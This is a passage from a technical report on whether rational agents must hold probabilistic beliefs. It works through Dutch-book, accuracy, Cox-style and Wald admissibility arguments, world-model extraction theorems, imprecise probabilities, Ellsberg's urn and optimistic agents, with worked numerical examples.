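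Christensen's examples are about people, and most of them have no counterpart in an agent that we know only through its guesses, because we observe no fears or inferences to check against its choices. Maher's view is therefore easier to accept for such an agent than for people. But it also makes the conclusion weaker, because saying that the agent has probabilistic beliefs then means only that its choices fit a certain pattern.

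This is close to what Sunehag and Hutter mean by calling the beliefs "implicit". They consider Savage's theory a poor description of human behaviour but a better design principle for artificial intelligence. They add that an agent with a single task, such as choosing between two pizza companies, may not need even implicit probabilities. A few fixed rules might be enough for another of their examples, a cleaning robot that earns rewards for collecting dust, loses reward if it falls down the stairs, and may have to recharge its battery to continue.

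### What an agent must know to reach many goals

An agent can also choose as if it had particular beliefs without having learned anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that we may be able to find beliefs and utilities that fit an agent acting purely at random. They therefore assume that the agent is competent rather than consistent, and prove that a competent agent's choices contain an accurate model of its surroundings.

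The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, which the agent can always observe. In each state the agent chooses one of at least two actions without randomising, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. The agent can reach any state from any other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

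To see how an observer can extract the model, suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can start by turning left, and succeed if the door then opens at most r times in ten presses. Or it can start by turning right, and succeed if the door opens more than r times. The best choice depends on r:

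| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left |

An agent that always makes the best choice switches from right to left when r reaches 3, so the observer can infer that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.26 and 0.35. More presses give a narrower range. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can make the wrong choice only when the two chances are nearly equal, so its switching point is still informative. The observer here uses goals to infer the agent's beliefs, as the earlier observer used the price of a ticket.

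For a transition with probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the extracted estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101, and about 0.02 when n is 1,001. Even if δ is 0.9, the error stays below 0.07 when n is 1,001. The estimates are less useful for rare transitions, where a small error can be large compared with the probability. The proof uses only n of the possible goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at the rest.

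A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they must reach immediately after their first action. An observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent, even if it is optimal. This matches Sunehag and Hutter's point about single tasks. In both cases, the agent needs a model only if it faces a wide enough range of demands.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that break the assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The extracted models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents became good at deeper goals. The experiments support the method only for small environments like this one.

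The theorem doesn't apply to the guessing game, because the hidden program prints its sequence once and the agent can't return to an earlier state to try again. It also supports a different conclusion, that an agent competent in the real environment can't be badly wrong about it, whereas Sunehag and Hutter's agent can be consistent and still be wrong. Richens and colleagues also describe a version that extracts the agent's own model, right or wrong, but they have to assume that the agent has such a model and acts almost optimally according to it. That version therefore can't be used to answer Christensen's question of whether the beliefs exist.

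Richens and colleagues write that the main theorem proves that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. If the agent is a neural network, its policy depends on its internal activations, so the information must be somewhere in them. That is more than Savage's theorem can establish, but it doesn't settle what form the information takes.

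*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that two of the theorem's assumptions are unnecessary. First, the agent can randomise, as long as its failure rate is below 1/2. At a failure rate of 1/2, it could choose between left and right by tossing a fair coin every time, which would reveal nothing. Second, agents that don't randomise can be tested with much simpler goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences of subgoals.

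Cifuentes's theorem also covers agents that can't fully observe the state they are in. It holds even if every state looks the same, which he admits is counterintuitive. This is possible because the goals still refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. After its first move it can act at random, and it only has to get right which of the two options is more likely to succeed. But if every state looks the same, the agent couldn't have learned this from its observations, so the theorem simply assumes that competence. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal in such a world without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

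## Do arguments from accuracy, plausibility and statistical risk agree?

Arguments from bets and preferences infer an agent's beliefs only from its choices, and Christensen doubts that this is enough. Two other arguments for probability avoid the problem. The accuracy argument compares degrees of belief directly with the truth, while the plausibility argument considers only how they combine. A theorem from statistics also relies on choices but assumes much less about them. It assumes only that the agent avoids a procedure when another never does worse and sometimes does better.

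### Closer to the truth whatever happens

Suppose an agent has a degree of belief of 0.6 in A and also 0.6 in not-A. If A is true, the ideal beliefs would have been 1 and 0, so the squared errors are 0.4² and 0.6², or 0.52 in total. If A is false, the two errors swap and the total is still 0.52. Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total of 0.50 in both cases, so the agent could have come closer to the truth without knowing anything more about A.

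In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, the philosopher James Joyce (1998) used this kind of fact to argue for the laws of probability. He agreed that a Dutch book reveals inconsistent preferences, but he wanted to know what was wrong with the beliefs themselves. He used Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. Someone who guesses that a baseball player will get two hits in his next ten at-bats is equally wrong whether the player gets three or ten. An estimate of two hits is much better if he gets three than if he gets ten. Joyce treats a degree of belief as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, so a degree of belief is more accurate the closer it is to the truth value.

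We can plot the belief in A on the horizontal axis and the belief in not-A on the vertical axis. The truth is either the point (1, 0) or the point (0, 1). Coherent beliefs sum to one, so they lie on the line between these two points. The beliefs (0.6, 0.6) lie off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The step to that point meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem it reduces the squared distance to both ends by the same amount, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. In Joyce's example, the beliefs are 0.6 and 0.2, and beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 are closer to the truth whether or not A is true.

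The same method works for more propositions. We can treat the agent's prices of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 for T1, T2 and "T1 or T2" as its beliefs. The truth values are (1, 0, 1) if the program is T1, (0, 1, 1) if it is T2, and (0, 0, 0) otherwise. Coherent beliefs are averages of these three points, weighted by their probabilities, so they fill the triangle with these points as its corners. The nearest point in the triangle is about (0.267, 0.167, 0.433), and moving there reduces the squared error by 0.0033 whichever program is running.

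The step from that point back to the agent's beliefs has the direction (1, 1, −1). Read as numbers of tickets, this means buying one ticket on T1 and one on T2 and selling one on "T1 or T2", which is the Dutch book that cost the agent 0.1. In general, an agent that buys and sells tickets at its own prices, in proportion to the corresponding step, is guaranteed a loss. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) prove in *Dominating countably many forecasts* that, for a large class of scoring rules, beliefs avoid a sure loss at betting exactly when no rival beliefs are more accurate in every case.

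No other beliefs can beat coherent beliefs in this way. The quadratic score is strictly proper, so a coherent agent's own beliefs have the smallest expected error by its own probabilities. Beliefs with a smaller error in every outcome would have an even smaller expected error, so no such beliefs exist.

### Which measure of error?

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extends this result from squared error to every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up over propositions. With the logarithmic score, for example, believing both A and not-A to degree 0.6 gives a penalty of 1.43 whether or not A is true, while believing both to degree 0.5 gives 1.39. The proof replaces squared distance with the gap between a convex curve and one of its tangents, and replaces Pythagoras's theorem with an inequality for this gap. *Necessary and Sufficient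 Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses later proofs that don't require the score to add up over propositions.

The result fails for absolute error, which is not proper. If an agent gives T1, T2 and T3 a degree of belief of 1/3 each, its absolute errors are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, or 4/3 in total, whichever program is running. An agent that gives all three programs 0 has a total error of 1. By this measure, the agent that is sure no program is running is always more accurate than the one with sensible probabilities.

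Joyce therefore needs a reason to reject absolute error that doesn't already assume the laws of probability. He criticises Roger Rosenkrantz for assuming that rational agents minimise their expected inaccuracy, because an incoherent agent has no single expectation to minimise. For example, an agent might give three exclusive possibilities 1/3 each but give "the second or the third" 3/4. By Rosenkrantz's principles, it should then give the first possibility 1/3 if it considers all three separately, but 4/13 if it groups the last two together (Joyce prints 4/10, apparently a slip).

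Joyce's own solution in 1998 was a list of axioms for measures of inaccuracy. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, argues that two of the axioms are implausible and that Joyce's argument fails without them. In 2009 Joyce argued for strict propriety directly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains. Under a measure that isn't strictly proper, some agent with probabilistic beliefs would expect different beliefs to be at least as accurate as its own, so its beliefs couldn't be the only rational response to any evidence. But Joyce thinks that every set of probabilities is the only rational response to some evidence. This premise favours probabilistic beliefs from the start by granting that they can be rational, but it doesn't assume that all other beliefs are irrational.

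Ben Levinstein objects that how much an error matters can depend on what is true. For example, someone's beliefs about a stranger's welfare matter much more if the two meet and fall in love. He shows that the dominance argument fails if the weights vary in this way. An agent might, for instance, count errors about false propositions four times as heavily as errors about true ones. Beliefs of 0.2 in A and 0.2 in not-A then have a total weighted error of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 whether A is true or false, while 0.5 and 0.5 have 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The laws of probability follow from accuracy only if the agent doesn't weight errors this way.

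### When evidence favours a beaten belief

Suppose an agent knows that a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, but believes heads to degree 0.6 and tails to degree 0.6. Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate however the coin lands, but they conflict with the known chance of heads. The same is true of every other pair that is more accurate in both cases. If the agent keeps 0.6 for heads, lowering its belief in tails increases its error if the coin lands tails, and raising it increases its error if the coin lands heads. A critic can therefore object that the accuracy argument supports only beliefs that conflict with the evidence.

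The natural reply is that the same evidence supports 0.4 for tails. Beliefs of 0.6 in heads and 0.4 in tails have a squared error of 0.32 for heads and 0.72 for tails, so they beat 0.6 and 0.6 only for heads. But no other pair beats 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases. On this reply, the accuracy argument shows that the original beliefs are flawed, and the evidence determines which coherent beliefs should replace them.

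The reply works because chances obey the laws of probability. If some evidence really supported 0.6 for a proposition and 0.6 for its opposite, the agent would have to choose between following its evidence and avoiding needless error, and dominance alone wouldn't show which matters more. The two don't conflict in the guessing game. The bits only rule programs out, so the evidence requires zeros for those programs and nothing else. The nearest coherent beliefs keep these zeros, because a ruled-out program has the value 0 in every remaining possibility.

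### Cox's rules for plausibility

The physicist Richard Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, traces his approach to an article he published in 1946. He didn't start from bets or errors. He assumed that an agent attaches a number, written Bel(V|U), to how plausible V is given U, and asked how such numbers must fit together. Joseph Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, states the two main requirements:

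- The plausibility of not-V given U depends only on Bel(V|U), through some function S.
- The plausibility of "V and V′" given U depends only on Bel(V′|V and U) and Bel(V|U), through some function F.

Ordinary probabilities meet both requirements, with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. Cox aimed to prove that any measure of plausibility that meets both is essentially the same as probability.

The product rule comes from calculating one plausibility in two ways. Let z be the plausibility that the hidden program's output begins with 0, y the plausibility of 01 given 0, and x the plausibility of 010 given 01. To find the plausibility of 010, the agent can first combine y and z to get the plausibility of 01, and then bring in x. Or it can first combine x and y to get the plausibility of 010 given 0, and then bring in z. The two results must agree:

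F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Cox proved that if a smooth function F satisfies this equation for all x, y and z, there are a function f and a constant C with

C f(F(x, y)) = f(x) f(y).

If we replace each plausibility x with g(x) = f(x)/C, F becomes ordinary multiplication, which is the product rule.

A similar equation for S has the solution S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m) for some positive number m, so xᵐ and S(x)ᵐ sum to one. Plausibilities are therefore probabilities after a change of scale. For example, Zynda's alternative beliefs of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 qualify because their square roots are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to one. Cox's theorem can't determine which of the two scales the agent uses.

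### Halpern's counterexample

The two calculations show only that the equation holds for numbers x, y and z that occur together in one chain of nested events. With finitely many outcomes, most triples never occur together in this way. Halpern uses this to construct an agent that meets Cox's requirements but whose plausibilities cannot be rescaled into probabilities.

Halpern's example has twelve outcomes in four groups of three. The agent's plausibilities are ratios of weights, except that Halpern moves a tiny weight δ from outcome 10 to outcome 11 whenever U contains all of outcomes 10, 11 and 12.

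| Outcomes | Weights within the group | First, given the first two | First two, given all three | First, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

(Halpern multiplies the weights in the later groups by 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁸.) In each row, F combines the third and fourth columns to give the last. By the second and fourth rows,

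F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.

By the first and third rows,

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.

The two results differ, so F doesn't satisfy Cox's equation. A change of scale that turned the plausibilities into probabilities would also turn F into multiplication, which does satisfy the equation, so no such change of scale exists. Halpern proves that this can happen even when S is 1 − x and F is infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing for positive arguments.

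The rationality axioms exclude this agent if its conditional plausibilities determine how it judges called-off contracts. (The following check is original to this report.) One such contract pays 2 if the outcome is 10, costs 3 if it is 11, and is called off otherwise. The contract is exactly fair under the agent's conditional plausibilities of 3/5 and 2/5, but its expected reward is negative under the agent's initial plausibilities, which are proportional to 3 − δ and 2 + δ. The agent therefore judges the same contract in two ways, which a bookmaker could exploit.

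Jeff Paris restored Cox's theorem in 1994 by adding several conditions, one of which Halpern considers problematic. This condition requires that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there is a chain of nested events whose conditional plausibilities come as close to those numbers as we like. No finite set of outcomes can satisfy it.

An infinite list of programs may not satisfy the condition either. Suppose programs T1, T2, T3, ... have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... An event with a probability near 3/4 must include T1. Any part of the event that includes T1 has at least about two-thirds of the event's probability, and any part without T1 has at most about one-third, so no part has about half.

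Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, gives other repairs:

- Extend the outcomes with endless coin tosses, as Savage did. The agent must then have plausibilities for many events that it never wanted to consider.
- Require the same functions F and S to work across a large family of different problems, so that the necessary chains exist in some of them.
- Require the equations for F and S to hold for all numbers, including those that are not the plausibility of anything. Halpern acknowledges that Cox did assume this for F, but sees little to justify the requirement for S.

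Halpern thinks probability has many other justifications, and he doesn't conclude that we should abandon it. He conjectures that every agent that meets Cox's requirements is in some sense close to having probabilities. *The Cox Theorem* gives a proof that doesn't assume continuity, but it also has to assign plausible values to unknown quantities.

### Wald's theorem about risk

The statistician Abraham Wald compared rules for turning data into decisions. Suppose one of two machines is running: machine A, which prints a 1 with probability 0.8, or machine B, which prints a 1 with probability 0.4. Before seeing any bits, the agent decides whether to play. If it declines, it loses 0.35. If it plays, it sees one bit and must then guess which machine is running, losing 1 if it is wrong. The risk of a rule is its expected loss, calculated for each machine separately.

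| Rule | Risk if A | Risk if B | Prior probabilities of A for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name A | 0 | 1 | 3/4 or more |
| Always name B | 1 | 0 | 1/3 or less |
| Name A after a 1, B after a 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1/3 to 3/4 |
| Name B after a 1, A after a 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | None |
| Decline to play | 0.35 | 0.35 | None |

A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. The fourth rule is inadmissible because the third has lower risk for both machines. No single rule in the table beats declining, but a random mixture does. If the agent follows the third rule with probability 0.85 and otherwise names B, its risks are 0.32 and 0.34.

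A graph shows why every admissible rule is best for some prior. Each rule is a point, with its risk under A on one axis and its risk under B on the other. Mixing two rules gives the points on the straight line between them, so all the available risks form a convex region. An admissible rule must lie on the lower left edge, because otherwise the agent could reduce both risks. A straight line touches the region at that point, with the whole region on or above it. The line's slope gives the prior, just as the border of the acceptance set gave the agent's probabilities. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) presents this argument for more general sets of states.

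A rule that is best for some prior is not always admissible, although *On Experiments* (2025) states that a rule is admissible exactly when it is best for some prior. Suppose that machine A never prints a 0 and machine B sometimes does. Always naming A is best for an agent that is certain of A, but it is inadmissible, because naming B after a 0 is equally good under A and better under B. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) avoids this problem, for finitely many states, by requiring the prior to give every state a positive probability.

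With infinitely many states, the theorem needs conditions that ensure the region includes its edge, such as compactness (roughly, that neither the states nor the decisions extend to infinity) and continuous risks. Without such conditions, some admissible rules may only be limits of rules that are best for a prior, as *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) explains.

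In the standard example, a single reading scatters around an unknown quantity in a bell curve with variance 1, and the loss is the squared error. For a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with variance v, the best estimate is v/(v + 1) times the reading. As v grows, the estimate approaches the reading. Reporting the reading is admissible, but no ordinary prior makes it the best estimate. The prior would have to spread evenly over an infinite line, like de Finetti's lottery.

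*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) gives a version for predictors of sequences, judged by their long-run average loss. For any collection of processes and any predictor, some Bayesian mixture of at most countably many of the processes does at least as well as the predictor on every process in the collection. However, a predictor is admissible only if its long-run loss is zero on every process. If it has a positive loss on some process, averaging its probabilities with those of that process removes the loss there without adding any elsewhere. For computable sequences, admissible predictors exist, because a mixture that gives every program some weight has zero long-run loss on all of them.

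### One prior for each table

Wald's theorem concerns one decision problem at a time, and the prior for which an agent's rule is best may change with the problem. In the two-machine example, an agent that minimises its worst-case risk follows the third rule with probability 5/6 and otherwise names B, which gives a risk of 1/3 under either machine. This mixture is best when the prior probability of A is 1/3. If the loss for wrongly naming A doubles and the agent can no longer decline, its new mixture is best when that prior probability is 1/2. The agent has learned nothing about the machines, so it makes little sense to call either prior its belief.

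Admissibility can also exclude very little. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies problems in which even unlimited data wouldn't determine whether a treatment helps, and proves that every rule is admissible in them, "regardless how eccentric it may appear". Similarly, if the agent in the guessing game scores only by naming the right program, naming any program that fits the data is admissible, because that guess is best for an agent that is certain the program is right.

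To get one prior for all tables, we have to add rewards across them. Suppose only T1 and T2 are possible, and the agent faces two tables. The first pays 3 for correctly naming T1 and 2 for correctly naming T2, and the second pays 2 for T1 and 3 for T2. The agent names T2 for the first table and T1 for the second. Each choice is admissible, but together they earn 2 whichever program is running, while the opposite choices would earn 3. This is a fault only if the total matters, which is the assumption behind closure under sums.

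### How independent are the arguments?

The accuracy argument and Wald's theorem share most of their mathematics with the argument from contracts. Each derives the probabilities from a boundary that separates a convex set from the options that would improve on it. If this separation step were wrong, all three would fail, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three unrelated proofs would be.

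The arguments differ more in their premises. The accuracy argument needs a strictly proper measure of error, which the argument from contracts does not. But it doesn't need the agent to accept the sum of two acceptable contracts, so Schick's objection to adding up bets doesn't apply to it. Wald's theorem assumes known chances for the data in each state and lets the agent randomise, but it doesn't need the agent to judge every contract. Its result for a single table is also weaker, since the prior may be different for another table.

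Cox's argument shares the fewest assumptions with the others. It lays down axioms for degrees of belief directly, an approach that Sunehag and Hutter contrast with their own behavioural one. It needs no rewards, measure of error or sums of bets, so someone who rejects all of these can still accept Cox's conclusion. But in finite cases, where the argument from contracts is strongest, his requirements don't establish that conclusion without further assumptions.

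Cox and Joyce both assume that an agent has one exact number for each proposition. Halpern calls this a strong assumption because it means the agent can compare the plausibility of any two events. Joyce calls it a useful fiction but an absurd description of real people. Sunehag and Hutter don't assume such numbers, but their completeness axiom has a similar effect. None of the three arguments therefore applies to an agent with no settled view on whether T1 is more likely than T2, and Wald's theorem gives that agent a prior only for the specific table it is considering.

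## Must an agent have a verdict on every contract?

Completeness rules out an agent with no settled view, and some of the people who built theorems on it had doubts about it. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, name von Neumann, Morgenstern and Anscombe among those who soon saw that a decision maker can't always compare two options, sometimes just because it lacks information about them.

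In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter write that completeness is "really describing the setting rather than an assumption", since the agent must answer every offer. But an agent that declines both (1, −1) and (−1, 1) has answered both offers. It breaks the axioms only because, under symmetry, declining one side of a bet counts as accepting the other. If "reject" means "decline", every agent satisfies completeness, and symmetry becomes the axiom that restricts the agent. On either reading, the question is whether an agent may decline both sides of a bet.

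### A range of probabilities

Suppose an agent has learned that the probability p that the next bit is 1 is between 0.3 and 0.6, but has no basis for choosing a number within that range. Each contract lists a reward for a 1, followed by a reward for a 0. The agent accepts a contract if the expected reward is positive for every p in the range. Expected reward is linear in p, so the agent only has to check p = 0.3 and p = 0.6.

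| Contract | Expected reward at p = 0.3 | Expected reward at p = 0.6 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.4) | 0.02 | 0.44 | Accept |
| (−1, 2) | 1.1 | 0.2 | Accept |
| (1, −1) | −0.4 | 0.2 | Decline |
| (−1, 1) | 0.4 | −0.2 | Decline |

The agent will buy a ticket on 1 for less than 0.3 and sell one for more than 0.6. At prices in between, it does neither. De Finetti's Mr B had to name one price for both buying and selling, but Zaffalon and Miranda point out that the buying and selling prices of a real good usually differ.

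In the earlier drawing of the plane, this agent's acceptance set is a wedge of about 147 degrees between the rays through (7, −3) and (−2, 3). It is narrower than the half-plane of an agent with a single probability and wider than the quarter-plane of the cautious agent, whose range runs from 0 to 1.

No bookmaker can guarantee that the agent loses, because every contract the agent accepts has a positive expected reward at p = 0.3. Any other set of probabilities protects an agent in the same way, so an agent doesn't need to narrow its range to a single number to avoid sure losses.

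Having no verdict is different from being indifferent. *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (2012) calls an agent indifferent about a contract if it accepts both the contract and its negative, and calls the contract indeterminate if the agent accepts neither. An observer can tell these apart by adding a small sure bonus. An agent with p = 0.5 is indifferent about (1, −1), so any bonus makes it prefer to accept. The agent with a range declines (1, −1) until the bonus reaches 0.4, and declines the other side of the bet, (−1, 1), until the bonus reaches 0.2.

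### Desirable gambles

A general theory of such agents grew out of de Finetti's work. As Zaffalon and Miranda tell it, Cedric Smith suggested that de Finetti's approach could allow for probabilities that are not exact, and Peter Williams turned the suggestion into axioms. Williams asked only which gambles (contracts with bounded rewards) a person finds desirable, without asking for prices. Few people noticed his work until Peter Walley built a larger theory on it. In this theory, a set of accepted contracts is coherent if it meets four conditions:

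1. It contains every contract that can win and cannot lose.
2. It does not contain the contract that pays zero in every outcome.
3. It contains every positive multiple of a contract in the set.
4. It contains the sum of any two contracts in the set.

The second condition makes "desirable" mean strictly better than nothing. It also excludes any contract that can lose and cannot win, because the first condition requires the agent to accept the opposite contract, and the two add up to zero. The main change from Sunehag and Hutter's axioms is the removal of completeness and symmetry.

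The agent states some contracts that it accepts, and the conditions determine what else it must accept. Suppose it agrees to buy a ticket on 1 for 0.3 and to sell one for 0.6, which are the contracts (0.7, −0.3) and (−0.4, 0.6). It must then accept (1, −0.4), because this is 4/3 of the first contract, or about (0.93, −0.4), plus about (0.07, 0), which cannot lose anything. But neither (1, −1) nor (−1, 1) follows from what it has agreed to, just as in logic a set of premises may neither imply nor contradict a sentence.

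De Vos, De Cooman and colleagues (2025) take this comparison further in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Dealing with Uncertainty in Quantum Mechanics*. A single probability distribution corresponds to a complete set of propositions, to which we can't add anything without a contradiction. They compare insisting on single probabilities to claiming that only complete sets of propositions are reasonable. The comparison explains why consistency can't force an agent to have an exact probability, but not how the agent should act when it must choose and its premises don't settle the matter, a problem that doesn't arise in logic.

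Consistency alone requires little of an agent. According to *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008), the smallest coherent set of accepted contracts contains only those that cannot lose. An agent can also accept so many contracts that some combination of them always loses. A computer can search a finite list of accepted contracts for such a combination using linear programming, and *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) covers methods for doing this.

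Probabilities can still describe an agent that has no verdict on some contracts. A coherent set is a convex cone, so apart from its border, it is the overlap of all the half-spaces that contain it. Each half-space corresponds to one list of probabilities, as in the finite theorem. The agent therefore accepts a contract when every list in some set gives it a positive expected value. If the agent must also accept one side of every bet, only one list is left.

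The agent can update each list by conditioning, but oddly, learning something can then turn an exact probability into a range. Suppose that one list gives T1, T2 and T3 the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Both lists give T2 a probability of 0.3. If the next bit rules out T1, the probability of T2 becomes 0.75 on the first list and about 0.43 on the second.

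If some list in the set gives the new evidence a probability of zero, the updating rule that Zaffalon and Miranda describe leaves the agent with no opinion about what the evidence leaves open. A set of contracts can hold more information than a set of lists. It can include contracts that the agent calls off unless the evidence arrives, and the agent can judge these even if it gives the evidence probability zero. The earlier agent that used outcome 2 only to break ties judged contracts of this kind.

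### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known reason for thinking that sensible people lack exact probabilities. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Possible expected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
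| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people strictly prefer betting on red to betting on black, and strictly prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". In each case they choose the bet whose chance they know. Sunehag and Hutter define a preference between two options as a verdict on their difference, so the first preference means strictly accepting (1, −1, 0), and the second means strictly accepting its negative, (−1, 1, 0). No probabilities allow both, because red would have to be both more and less probable than black.

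If the person would pay 0.01 for each switch, the two switches cancel out and leave a sure loss of 0.02. But the loss is sure only if the person holds a bet from each pair at the same time. A bet on red and a bet on "black or yellow" together pay exactly 1 whatever the colour, and so do a bet on black and a bet on "red or yellow". Someone who saw both pairs at once would have no reason to pay for either switch. The choices look like a mistake only if we require a person to judge each pair as part of a package, as the sum axiom does.

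The rule that accepts a contract only when every probability favours it doesn't explain the common choices. The chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the expected reward of (1, −1, 0) lies between −1/3 and 1/3. An agent that uses the rule therefore has no verdict on either pair, and may make the common choices or the opposite ones.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that does explain these choices. Their agent values each option at its lowest expected reward over a set of probability distributions, and chooses the option with the highest value. Red is then worth 1/3 and black 0, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3.

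They derived the rule by changing Anscombe and Aumann's axioms. They restricted the independence axiom to cases where the part that two options share has the same value in every outcome, and added an axiom that mixing two equally good options never makes the agent worse off. For example, bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0 by the worst-case rule. But if a fair coin decides which of the two bets the agent holds, the chance of winning is 1/3 no matter how many balls are black.

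Gilboa and Schmeidler kept completeness. Their agent can rank every pair of options because their rule gives each option a number. But like the earlier agent that judged contracts by their worst outcome, its preference between two options doesn't depend only on the difference between them. With p between 0.3 and 0.6, it prefers a ticket on 0, worth 0.4 by their rule, to a ticket on 1, worth 0.3, yet it declines the difference, (−1, 1). Ellsberg's urn is therefore a problem for Sunehag and Hutter's definition of preference even if an agent must be able to compare every pair of options.

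### An agent that hopes for the best

Sunehag and Hutter loosened their own axioms in 2015, in the opposite direction. The cautious agent may decline both sides of a bet, while their "rational optimist" may accept both. The new axioms mostly concern what the agent rejects:

- It either accepts or rejects each contract, and never does both.
- If it rejects a contract, it accepts the opposite one.
- If it rejects two contracts, it rejects their sum and any positive multiples of them.
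- It rejects every sure loss.

They prove that such an agent has a set of lists of probabilities and, except in ties, accepts a contract when its expected reward is positive under at least one list. Given several options, the agent chooses the one with the highest possible expected reward. Swapping accepting and rejecting in the axioms gives a pessimistic agent, which accepts a contract only when its expected reward is positive under every list.

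The optimist gives up the cautious agent's protection. With p between 0.3 and 0.6, it accepts both (1, −1.1), which has an expected reward of 0.16 at p = 0.6, and (−1.1, 1), which has an expected reward of 0.37 at p = 0.3. Together the two bets lose 0.1 whatever the next bit is. Sunehag and Hutter answer that an agent making a series of decisions doesn't accept several bets at a time. That fairly describes an agent that picks one action and then sees what happens, but an agent that could take on the second bet before the next bit appeared could still lose this way.

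They accept this risk because an agent may have to act to learn. Suppose one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8, and another returns between 0.2 and 0.85. If every value in each interval is equally likely, the expected returns are 0.75 and 0.525, so the strict axioms require the first option. The optimist compares the best possible returns, 0.8 and 0.85, and may choose the second. It would never choose an option that returns between 0 and 0.3, since even the best return from that option is below the worst return from the first. Sunehag and Hutter note that some learning algorithms do choose such an option, because they have phases in which they pick whatever is most uncertain.

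The optimist's choice is sensible if enough rounds remain. Suppose, for simplicity, that the safe option always returns 0.75 and the uncertain one has a fixed return that the agent discovers by trying it once. Trying it loses 0.225 on average compared with the safe option. With probability 0.1/0.65, or about 0.15, the return turns out to be above 0.75, and the agent then gains 0.05 on average in every later round. On average, the later gains therefore make up for this loss if at least 30 rounds follow. An agent that could plan its entire life would work this out from a single list of probabilities. Sunehag and Hutter say that their strict axioms suit an agent of that kind, and offer the looser ones for agents that can plan only a short way ahead.

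Optimism also has guarantees that maximising expected reward lacks. Suppose the true environment is one of finitely many deterministic ones. An optimistic agent follows the plan that would earn the most in the most favourable environment it has not ruled out. Either it gets what that environment predicts, or an observation contradicts the prediction and the agent rules that environment out. Since there are finitely many environments to rule out, the agent can make only a limited number of errors, meaning steps at which it is not acting close to optimally from that point on. The limit grows in proportion to the number of environments, which is the best rate possible in general. If a smaller set of laws generates the environments, the limit grows with the number of laws, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of environments.

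These guarantees don't ensure high rewards. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent that destroys itself makes no errors afterwards, because it can no longer do any better. The argument for optimism also doesn't apply to the guessing game, because the hidden program prints the same next bit whatever the agent guesses, so the agent learns nothing extra by taking a risk. Sunehag and Hutter note that for passive prediction of this kind, people usually combine a set of probabilities with caution.

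### Missing probability as ignorance

Solomonoff-style beliefs don't quite form a single probability distribution, because they give weight to programs that print a few bits and then stall. The probabilities that the sequence continues with 0 and with 1 can therefore add up to less than the probability of the sequence so far. Sunehag and Hutter exclude such programs, but an agent can't in general compute which ones to exclude.

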